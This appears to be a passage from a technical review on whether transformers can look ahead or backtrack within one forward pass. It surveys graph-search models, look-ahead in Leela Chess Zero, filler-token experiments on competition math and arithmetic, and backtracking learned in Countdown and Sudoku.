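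Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find this solution under favorable conditions. They set the first layer and part of the second by hand, and trained the rest on relabeled copies of one carefully chosen graph. They tested the model at 64,325 points in searches of 300 random graphs with 16 vertices. With enough training, it chose a valid move every time.

Saparov's results were less encouraging when the whole network had to learn from examples. Three layers were enough to learn written depth-first search at every graph size tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. At 35 vertices, larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation.

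Saparov and colleagues also split each step in two. The model first picked a visited vertex that still had unexplored children, then named one of those children. On large graphs it did the first part well and the second poorly, even though the second only requires finding an edge in the prompt. As in Frydenlund's experiment, the models had more trouble following edges than choosing where to go.

Backtracking may be one of the easier search methods for a model to learn. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on written solutions to 200,000 shortest-path problems. Models trained on long depth-first searches found the best path more often than models trained on the most efficient method.

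Written search and parallel search can also work together. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a model with k layers, where k is at least 3, can check before each written move whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. This gives 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. If the goal is in range, the model can head toward it and avoid dead ends. Otherwise it has to explore and backtrack, so the extra layers don't guarantee a much shorter search in the worst case. The proof applies to models in which every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, which standard language models do not allow.

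## Leela Chess Zero: looking ahead without a search tree

The graph-searching transformers were small, and researchers trained them on puzzles made for the purpose. Leela Chess Zero is one of the world's strongest chess engines, an open-source program built to win games. It combines a neural network with a program that searches through moves and replies. The network can play without the search program, picking each move in a single forward pass, and it plays far better than most amateurs this way. Strong chess usually requires anticipating the opponent's replies, so researchers have looked for signs that the network looks ahead on its own.

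### A transformer that reads a board

Most of this research uses a version of the network with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token, and every layer revises the hidden state at each square. After the last layer, a part called the policy head gives every legal move a probability. It computes a move's score only from the hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

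Leela's network is not a language model. It outputs a move instead of text, and each square can attend to all the others, while a token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. Its training is also unusually favorable to look-ahead, because the network learns to match in one pass the moves that a search program selected after hundreds. Ordinary text rarely trains a language model to look ahead so directly.

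Leela's network and a language model are both limited to a fixed number of layers that each run once per forward pass. Leela can therefore show that a network can learn to look ahead within a single pass, but not that any language model has learned to.

### Evidence from one line of play

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied what the network computes when it solves chess puzzles. In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network uses the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

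The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move. To remove puzzles that simple rules of thumb could solve, they discarded any puzzle where a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept only those where Leela gave each correct move at least 50% probability and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles.

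For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then copied the hidden state at one square from the pass on the changed board into the pass on the original. At layer 10, copying the state at the square where the third move lands had an average effect large enough to cut the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square where the first move lands and the one they had changed, the most influential other square would have cut it only to about 37%.

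This shows that the square matters, but not what the network stores there. The effect was also weaker when the opponent did not reply by capturing the piece that had just moved. Such captures occur in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, so the selection favors positions where the effect is stronger.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, made much less difference in most puzzles, but in more than a tenth of them the effect was large enough to cut a probability of 50% to below 18%. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. On puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away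 from the third move's square. This had an effect at least that large in 60% of cases, which suggests that the network works out what the piece could do from that square, though these heads probably have simpler uses too.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from hidden states. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, and the 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the best line is nearly forced.

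The probe shows that the information is present in the network, and the other experiments show that the network depends on it. Together they are good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, and they do not fully describe how it looks ahead.

### Longer lines and competing ones

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these methods to puzzles with solutions of five and seven moves. The network had only a little information about the seventh move (the player's fourth). Changing the hidden state at that move's square had a small effect, and a probe trained on the network identified the square only slightly more often than a probe trained on a random network.

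Which heads matter also depends on the kind of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer is more active when it does not. The first head responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so the network seems to have a general method that it can apply at several distances ahead within one pass.

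To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move had its own predictable continuation. Only about 600 qualified. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which Cruz takes as a sign that it considers both.

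But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one of the two leading moves tends to strengthen the other. The experiment shows that a move's score depends on its own continuation, but not that the network compares the two continuations before producing the scores. Cruz also acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

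Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network computes the scores of different candidate moves largely in parallel. This is closer to path merging, which extends many branches of a graph at once, than to trying one move after another. The network can also misjudge simple positions. In one example, it ranked a pawn capture (35.8%) above a queen move that was immediate checkmate (28.8%), apparently because it gave too much weight to defense.

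### Checkmates found and then dropped

The network can make such mistakes even when look-ahead has worked. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They read off the network's preferred move after each layer by switching off the later layers and passing the hidden states to the policy head. In some puzzles, the network preferred the winning move at an earlier layer but later switched to another. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

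When so many layers are read, a correct move will sometimes rank first by luck. But when Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the feedforward network in the last layer, so luck at some early layer cannot explain most of them.

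The network usually replaced a forcing move with a safer one. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. To test whether a learned preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the hidden states near the end of the pass to put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

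On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the adjustment does more than restore answers found at an earlier layer and then lost. Favoring attacking moves will help with puzzles anyway, because their solutions are often attacks. The experiment supports the explanation but probably overstates how often a preference for safety was the only problem.

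That preference is useful in ordinary games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a newer Leela network further on puzzles alone. The network became much better at puzzles but lost roughly 260 points of playing strength. Skipping the last layer would not help either, because that layer raised the playing strength of the network that Sandmann and colleagues studied from 1,670 to 2,268.

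The forgotten puzzles show that a forward pass can replace an early choice with a different one. A backtracking solver drops a choice because it failed a test, but here the network dropped a move that its look-ahead supported. The last layer's output is final, even if it conflicts with what earlier layers computed.

A few more passes would usually have exposed the mistake. The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates each side's chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the winning move and on the position after the move it had chosen. The value head rated the winning move higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. But the network cannot start those passes itself, so other software must run them.

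Related studies of language models have found that a correct answer is readable in the middle layers, but later layers replace it with one that matches false examples in the prompt or agrees with the user.

### The same network inside a search

Leela's search program runs these extra passes. It uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions and explores the most promising parts of it. For each move a in a position s, the program stores the policy head's probability P, the number of visits N so far, and the mean value Q of the positions examined after that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each round starts from the position on the board and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

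Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here c is a number that grows slowly as visits accumulate. The program runs the network once to evaluate each new position it reaches. It then updates the mean value of every move that led there, reversing the sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

Suppose there are only two legal moves. A quiet move has a probability of 0.84 and a mean value of 0.1 after nine visits, and a sacrifice has a probability of 0.16 and a value of 0.5 after one visit. If c is 1.75, their scores are 0.56 and 0.94, so the program looks at the sacrifice next. If it then finds a strong reply for the opponent, the value of the sacrifice falls and the program can return to the quiet move. The tree still stores all its results for both moves. De Groot's chess players also set moves aside and came back to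 them.

The user limits how many positions the program may examine, but the program stops sooner if no other move can overtake the most visited one. It therefore spends less time when one move is clearly ahead than when several are close.

Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, using the same network throughout:

| Positions examined, at most | Forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the winning move |
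|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The first figure is zero because these are puzzles the network gets wrong on its own. The network's mistaken preference still slows the search down. When the researchers took the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead of the last, a search of eight positions solved 75.3% of the puzzles.

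### How much strength search adds

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured several systems in one tournament, including their own 270-million-parameter transformer, which had learned to predict how Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, would rate each move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) later tested a stronger Leela network, Leela-CF, and used that transformer's rating to set their scale.

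| System | One pass per turn | One pass per legal move | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, 2024 test | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2,299 | – |
| Leela-CF | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

Search raised the 2024 Leela network's rating by 566 points over a single pass, so the version with search should take about 96% of the points in a match between the two. The newer network chooses better moves in one pass, but without search it is still rated 484 points below the older one with search. Longer searches add more, with diminishing returns. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. These ratings use a different scale, so only the differences between them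 are useful here.

The middle column shows that "without search" can still mean many forward passes. The 270-million-parameter transformer rates each legal move in its own forward pass, and a typical position has about 30 legal moves. It compares all the immediate options, but any look-ahead beyond them has to happen inside each pass.

That transformer also reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues object that online ratings are well above those from in-person games, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The gap between 2,895 and 2,299 for the same system shows how much a rating depends on the opponents.

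A network that starts afresh every turn can also fail to finish a game it is winning. Ruoss and colleagues found that when several moves seemed certain to win, their system sometimes switched between plans without completing any of them, and could draw or even lose. Its input did not include earlier positions, so it also could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. To work around these problems, they had Stockfish choose among the winning moves and used separate code to check for repetitions.

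More layers may not be enough to close the gap. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small version of their transformer while keeping its parameter count the same. It solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

### Does the network test alternatives?

Leela's network evaluates alternatives, and in difficult positions it takes later moves into account. Nobody has shown that it follows one line, finds a flaw and switches to another because of it. It clearly lacks two of the five requirements for the number puzzle. It has no way to undo a choice, and it has no stopping rule, since every position gets the same 15 layers. Its search state is partial, because information about a line fades within a few moves. It seems able to test a line, but the result does not always determine its move. None of these studies found a record of lines the network had tried and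 rejected.

Further training can improve the network's choices without giving it the ability to search. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network by having it play against itself without search, which raised its accuracy on puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% and on checkmates in four from 77% to 81%. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network got wrong, the winning move was its second choice. The training fixed some of these errors, but it fixed no puzzle in which the original network had given the winning move a probability below about 5%.

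## Competition mathematics answered at once

Adding a search program raised the Leela network's rating by hundreds of points. Researchers can similarly test a language model with and without written reasoning. Greenblatt did this with 907 fairly easy competition problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

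### Making a model answer immediately

Greenblatt told the model to reply with "Answer:" and a number, without explanation or reasoning. Before each problem, he showed it ten others with only their answers. With Anthropic's models, he also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply, so the model's first token had to be part of the answer. He couldn't do this with the other models, so he put the word at the end of the question instead.

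The problems also had to be ones the models had not memorized. Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of problems from older contests and a standard benchmark called MATH, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of memorization and looked for more obscure material. He used about 600 problems from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from a university-run tournament that took place after the models' training data ended.

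On all three groups, success fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Greenblatt thinks memorization may still affect the results somewhat, and more than 2% of the reference answers are probably wrong. But Opus 4.5 solved 97.6% of the easier problems when it could reason in writing, so wrong reference answers explain little of the difference between 45% and 91%.

### What one pass can and can't solve

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. In a version of the test that repeated each question five times, Opus 4.5 immediately solved about half the problems it rated at three to four minutes. No students took the test, so the times are only the model's estimates.

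One of these problems is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5, the next has 3 and the last pair is forced, so there are 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways. The calculation is short and never reaches a dead end, and Opus 4.5 got it right.

It got another problem wrong, about a soccer league with eight teams, where a win is worth 2 points and a tie 1. After 40 games, the top four teams have 15, 13, 12 and 11 points, one team is fifth, and three are tied for sixth. The task is to find how many points the fifth team has. The 40 games produced 80 points, and the top four teams have 51 of them, which leaves 29 for the other four. If the three tied teams had 6 points each, the fifth would have 11 and be tied with the fourth. If they had 7 each, the fifth would have 8, which works. Solving the problem this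 way takes a small search, with one failed attempt.

This failure does not prove that the model got the problem wrong because it couldn't backtrack. Opus 4.5 also failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, even though there are only 90 three-digit palindromes and a network could in principle check them all in parallel.

The gap between 45% and 91% therefore can't be attributed to backtracking alone. Written steps also let a model carry out long calculations that need no backtracking, and Greenblatt describes many of the problems as requiring almost no insight beyond basic algebra. Retrying failed ideas must account for some of the gap, but the experiment does not show how much.

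### Asking the same question five times

Greenblatt then gave the model more text to process without letting it write anything. When he repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 solved 49.2% with two copies, 51.3% with three and 51.2% with five. When he instead added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, the score rose to 51.0%. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well.

A gain of six percentage points is about 54 problems out of 907, far more than chance would explain. But it closes only about an eighth of the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lets models that can benefit from it handle problems about 1.3 times as long.

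As in the two-hop tests, extra text gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers. Suppose, for example, layer 40 at one filler position detects that an idea has failed. Layer 41 can use that information at the same position or any later one, but layer 1 at the next position cannot, because its input is a token Greenblatt chose in advance rather than one the model wrote.

London and Kanade (2025) proved this in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. They use each filler position to represent one gate or wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers to compute each layer of gates. More filler therefore allows a larger circuit but not a deeper one. With enough filler, and numbers precise enough to store a position, a transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC0, the class it was already limited to without filler. *Exact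 Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) contains a similar proof. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that padding expands the workspace, while looping adds sequential depth.

### Arithmetic, and models that gained nothing

Greenblatt also generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down. The innermost product is −805. Dividing it by 30 gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, so the answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations have to happen in order, and only the first bracket can run alongside the others. Nobody has to guess or go back.

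The table shows the share of problems that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, then 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
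| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

Any gains by the last four models could be due to chance, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with repetition. The models that benefited were mostly those that already did well, but success on one kind of problem does not predict success on another. Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gained nothing on arithmetic but rose from 31.6% to 35.8% on the competition problems when Greenblatt repeated them.

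The strangest result is that Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53% to 32% with filler, even though filler raised its score on the competition problems from 46% to 53%. Greenblatt does not explain the fall. Gemini's results are also less certain in general, as in the two-hop tests.

### Learning to use dots

Earlier models had not shown this ability. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. They wanted to know whether transformers were incapable of using filler or had not learned to, so they trained a small four-layer model on a task suited to filler.

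The model received a list of numbers and had to decide whether any three added up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The numbers 15, 27 and 78 qualify, because 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 and 5 + 7 + 8 = 20. A row of dots can help because each dot's position can hold the sum of one pair. The next layer can then check at all the dots at once whether a third number completes the triple. On lists of 12 numbers, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. Models that had to answer immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, even with five times as much training.

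However, the model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs. When every training example contained dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues also tried examples with a more natural kind of reasoning, which checked a triple's second digit only if its first digits had added up to zero. Eight of nine models trained on these did not learn to use the dots. In this kind of reasoning, each step depends on the last result, so the steps cannot be spread over positions that compute at the same time.

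People usually reason in this dependent way when they write, so it is surprising that recent models benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt found the first measurable gain from repetition in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. Nobody has shown how models pick up the ability. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to teach it to Qwen3 235B through reinforcement learning and training on examples, but neither method produced a lasting benefit.

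### Is it only the wording of the prompt?

Models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so just telling a model that it has "extra space to process the problem" might improve its performance. Greenblatt checked this after a reader raised the possibility, and found that the improvement came from the filler tokens themselves. When he announced filler but left it out, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost the same as its baseline without filler. When he included the filler without explaining it, the model scored 50.4%, and when he called the numbers "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%.

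The position of filler tokens in the prompt matters too. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" before or after arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% without filler, 52.5% with filler after the problem and 44.2% with filler before it. Filler tokens that come before the problem cannot attend to it, so the model cannot work on the problem at those positions.

### A second reading

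Repeating the question may also help because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole question. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so in the first copy, those at the start cannot draw on the rest of the question.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition at Google on seven models. In one task, the model is given a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%, because the request is already in the context when the model processes the second copy of the list. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question. It significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of models and tests, and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did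 not help.

Leviathan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode but did not force them to answer with their first token, so the test is looser than Greenblatt's. *PARTREP* (2026) further supports the second-reading explanation. It describes a method that repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the surrounding text and keeps most of the benefit of repeating everything.

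Reading the problem a second time explains why GPT-5.2 gained eight points on arithmetic when the problem was repeated and almost nothing from filler. It does not explain why counting to 300 helped Opus 4.5 as much as five copies of the problem did.

### Intermediate results at the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute internally at filler positions. One task gives the model short equations with meaningless variable names, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The steps go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164, each depending on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

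Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats the hidden state at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and reads off the tokens it favors. At the filler positions, they found the intermediate values, with earlier steps in earlier layers. To check whether DeepSeek V3 used these values, they took 409 pairs of problems that differed in one intermediate value and copied the stored attention data for the filler from one problem to the other. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases and produced the other problem's exact answer in only 6%, but on average that answer rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

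These results count against the idea that filler only helps a model recall facts, since the equations contain every number the model needs. Filler does help with recall in other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death, filler raised its accuracy from 54% to 72%. When the model had to add two facts and got the answer wrong, its hidden states still contained both facts but not their sum.

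Parallel positions probably help so much with a chain of four dependent steps because the chain already fits within the layers of one pass, but the model does not carry it out reliably in the few positions it has. Without filler, the same values appear in the same order at the position where the model has to answer. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler is more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like written reasoning, though they base this on a visual comparison for one task.

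Some of the benefit of filler may be unrelated to the problem being solved. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, Qwen3 235B kept some of its improvement on multiplication. They suggest that filler can also help by changing where the model directs its attention. Filler can hurt just as indirectly. Qwen3.5 397B, a newer Alibaba model, multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 91% of the time without filler, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, largely because it stopped giving short answers. Nobody has tested whether something similar happened to Gemini 3 Pro.

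The model might also make several attempts in parallel and use the best, which would be closest to search. Baherwani and colleagues raise this idea because reinforcement learning with filler made Qwen3 235B more likely to get a problem right at least once in eight tries, but hardly more likely to get it right on a single try. They call the idea speculative and have no direct evidence that the hidden states hold competing answers. Brauer and colleagues found the steps of one calculation and did not look for competing calculations. Even if the model does work this way, no attempt can start over after another has failed at the top of the network.

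### Newer models

Baherwani and colleagues repeated the arithmetic test on 13 models in 2026, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, close to Greenblatt's result, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 51.0% to 61.7%. Most open-weight models did not improve on arithmetic, though several improved at multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, rose from 70.6% to 77.9% on multiplication but fell slightly on arithmetic.

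The largest improvement in their results is probably misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score appeared to rise from 62% to 92%. But Anthropic does not let users write the start of this model's replies, and when the researchers asked it for counting filler, it wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. They discarded those replies, and since models tend to reason on harder problems, the remaining problems were easier than average. Opus 4.5 also tended to write out its reasoning, and its score on this test fell from 67% to about 58% once the researchers prevented it from doing so.

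OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplications without any filler. Baherwani and colleagues could not write the start of its replies either, but the small margins of error suggest that they discarded few of them. Greenblatt thinks GPT-6 Astra can solve hard competition problems without written steps, which also suggests that 45% was one model's result in 2025, not a lasting limit on immediate answers. There was still a limit in 2026, however. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models could already multiply three-digit numbers immediately, while frontier models could not multiply five-digit numbers without written steps.

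## Countdown and Sudoku: backtracking in text against fresh attempts

The competition problems could not show how much written reasoning helps by letting a model retry failed ideas and how much by letting it carry out long calculations. Puzzles make the two easier to separate, because researchers can train one model to write out a whole search, including dead ends, and another to write only solutions. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The backtracking model did better on Sudoku, but on Countdown it did worse than the solutions-only model, which could make many fresh attempts.

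### How a model returns to an earlier state

One puzzle in the Countdown training text is to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, and every state of the search has a label. After two failed attempts to make 16 from 18 and 11, the text continues "Moving to Node #0,0" and again lists 11, 22 and 18 as the available numbers. A model that writes this line uses attention to find the old state in the text and copies it to the end, where the next forward pass can start from it.

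To do this reliably, a model has to decide whether to go on or go back, and then find the right place to return to. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, designed a two-layer transformer by hand that does both while exploring a graph. At each step it records the current vertex, its neighbors, its parent (the vertex from which the search first reached it) and every vertex visited so far. The first layer counts the unvisited neighbors, g, and computes

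max(0, g) − max(0, g − 1)

which is 1 if any are left and 0 if there are none. In the second layer, one attention head looks up an unvisited neighbor when the result is 1, and another looks up the parent when it is 0.

The search may have been at the parent several times already. The basic design picks the earliest visit, which is enough to continue the search. Dutta and colleagues also built a four-layer version that measures how much a tree branches, passing results up from each finished branch. It needs the most recent visit to the parent, because only that record includes the branches finished so far. Its attention head therefore gives each earlier step t the score

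λ · m + t

where m is 1 if the search was at the parent and 0 otherwise, and λ is larger than any step number. Suppose λ is 100 and the search was at the parent at steps 0, 2 and 4. Those steps score 100, 102 and 104, while step 5, at a child, scores only 5. The head picks step 4.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design for searching trees. Like Ma and Sojoudi's design, it lowers the score of branches already tried, so the search goes back up the tree once no untried branches are left.

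These designs show what a transformer can do with the right weights, but language models may not have learned such weights. For a graph with n vertices, each step in Dutta and colleagues' design is a list of more than 6n numbers, far more than one token of ordinary text can hold. A language model has to spell out such a state over many tokens or piece it together from earlier ones. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that models often misjudge when to return to the parent if the text does not restate which branches they have tried.

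### From search programs to training text

Early attempts to make language models search left the search to other software. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) did this for the Game of 24. With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4 succeeded at the game only 4% of the time, according to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023). In *Tree of Thoughts*, the model proposes next equations and rates each resulting state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", based on whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. A separate program stores the states, keeps the promising ones and prompts the model to continue from them.

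For the Game of 24, the program used breadth-first search, which carries several options forward together and so never has to return to a discarded one. It did much better than ordinary prompting but used more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the total at roughly 280 model calls per game, based on about 70 states with four calls each. The same method can also run a depth-first search, which does backtrack.

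In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer from scratch to search in its own text. The training data recorded everything that simple programs tried while playing Countdown, including their mistakes. The model's accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on the best path. After further training, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the programs could solve.

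The Chinese company DeepSeek took another route with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its reinforcement learning used simple rules to check final answers, without scoring each step along the way. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, note that the model's chains of thought grew longer during this training. Backtracking is common in the reasoning of R1 and OpenAI's o1 models, according to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*

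### Does reinforcement learning create the habit?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which Cai and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning greatly improved a Qwen model but barely helped a Llama model. A little training on examples of habits such as checking and backtracking allowed models that had lacked them to improve as well. This is good evidence that the habits help cause the improvement.

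Cai and colleagues found much the same when they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. On most puzzles it learned to reason in a straight line, without backtracking. On Countdown it sometimes retried, but tended to redo the whole calculation instead of returning to the step that had failed. It learned nothing on Sudoku, where its reward stayed at 0.1 out of 1, the reward for putting the answer in the right format.

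They then gave models worked examples before reinforcement learning, varying how many times each example entered a wrong branch and returned. The table shows accuracy after both stages:

| Game and number of backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, none | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown, one | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown, two | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
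| Countdown, three | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, none | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku, one | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku, five | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku, ten | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles call for more backtracking in the training examples. On ARC-1D, an easier puzzle about transforming rows of cells, all three models did best with none. The broad pattern is convincing, but the exact numbers are doubtful. The smallest model scored 28.9% on Sudoku with five backtracks but zero with one or ten, so training must be quite unstable.

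Backtracking can also emerge when none of the initial training examples contain it. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a small transformer to write direct routes through graphs with dead ends. It sometimes took a wrong turn, went back and still reached the goal. The researchers then repeatedly trained it on its own successful answers, including these recoveries. After four rounds, the share of problems it solved with a valid chain rose from 21% to 92%, and its successful chains became longer.

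*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves a related result for a much simpler model, a table of probabilities for moving from one edge of a graph to the next. The graph has W branches, each passing through K pairs of points joined by L parallel edges. At first, the model picks at random among all the available edges, including those that lead back.

Training on shortest paths teaches this model to go forward but doesn't change how it behaves on the way back. To leave a wrong branch, it has to choose the one edge that leads further back instead of any of the L edges that lead forward again. It has to do this K times in a row, because any wrong choice takes it back to the dead end. Reaching the goal takes about W · L^K steps on average.

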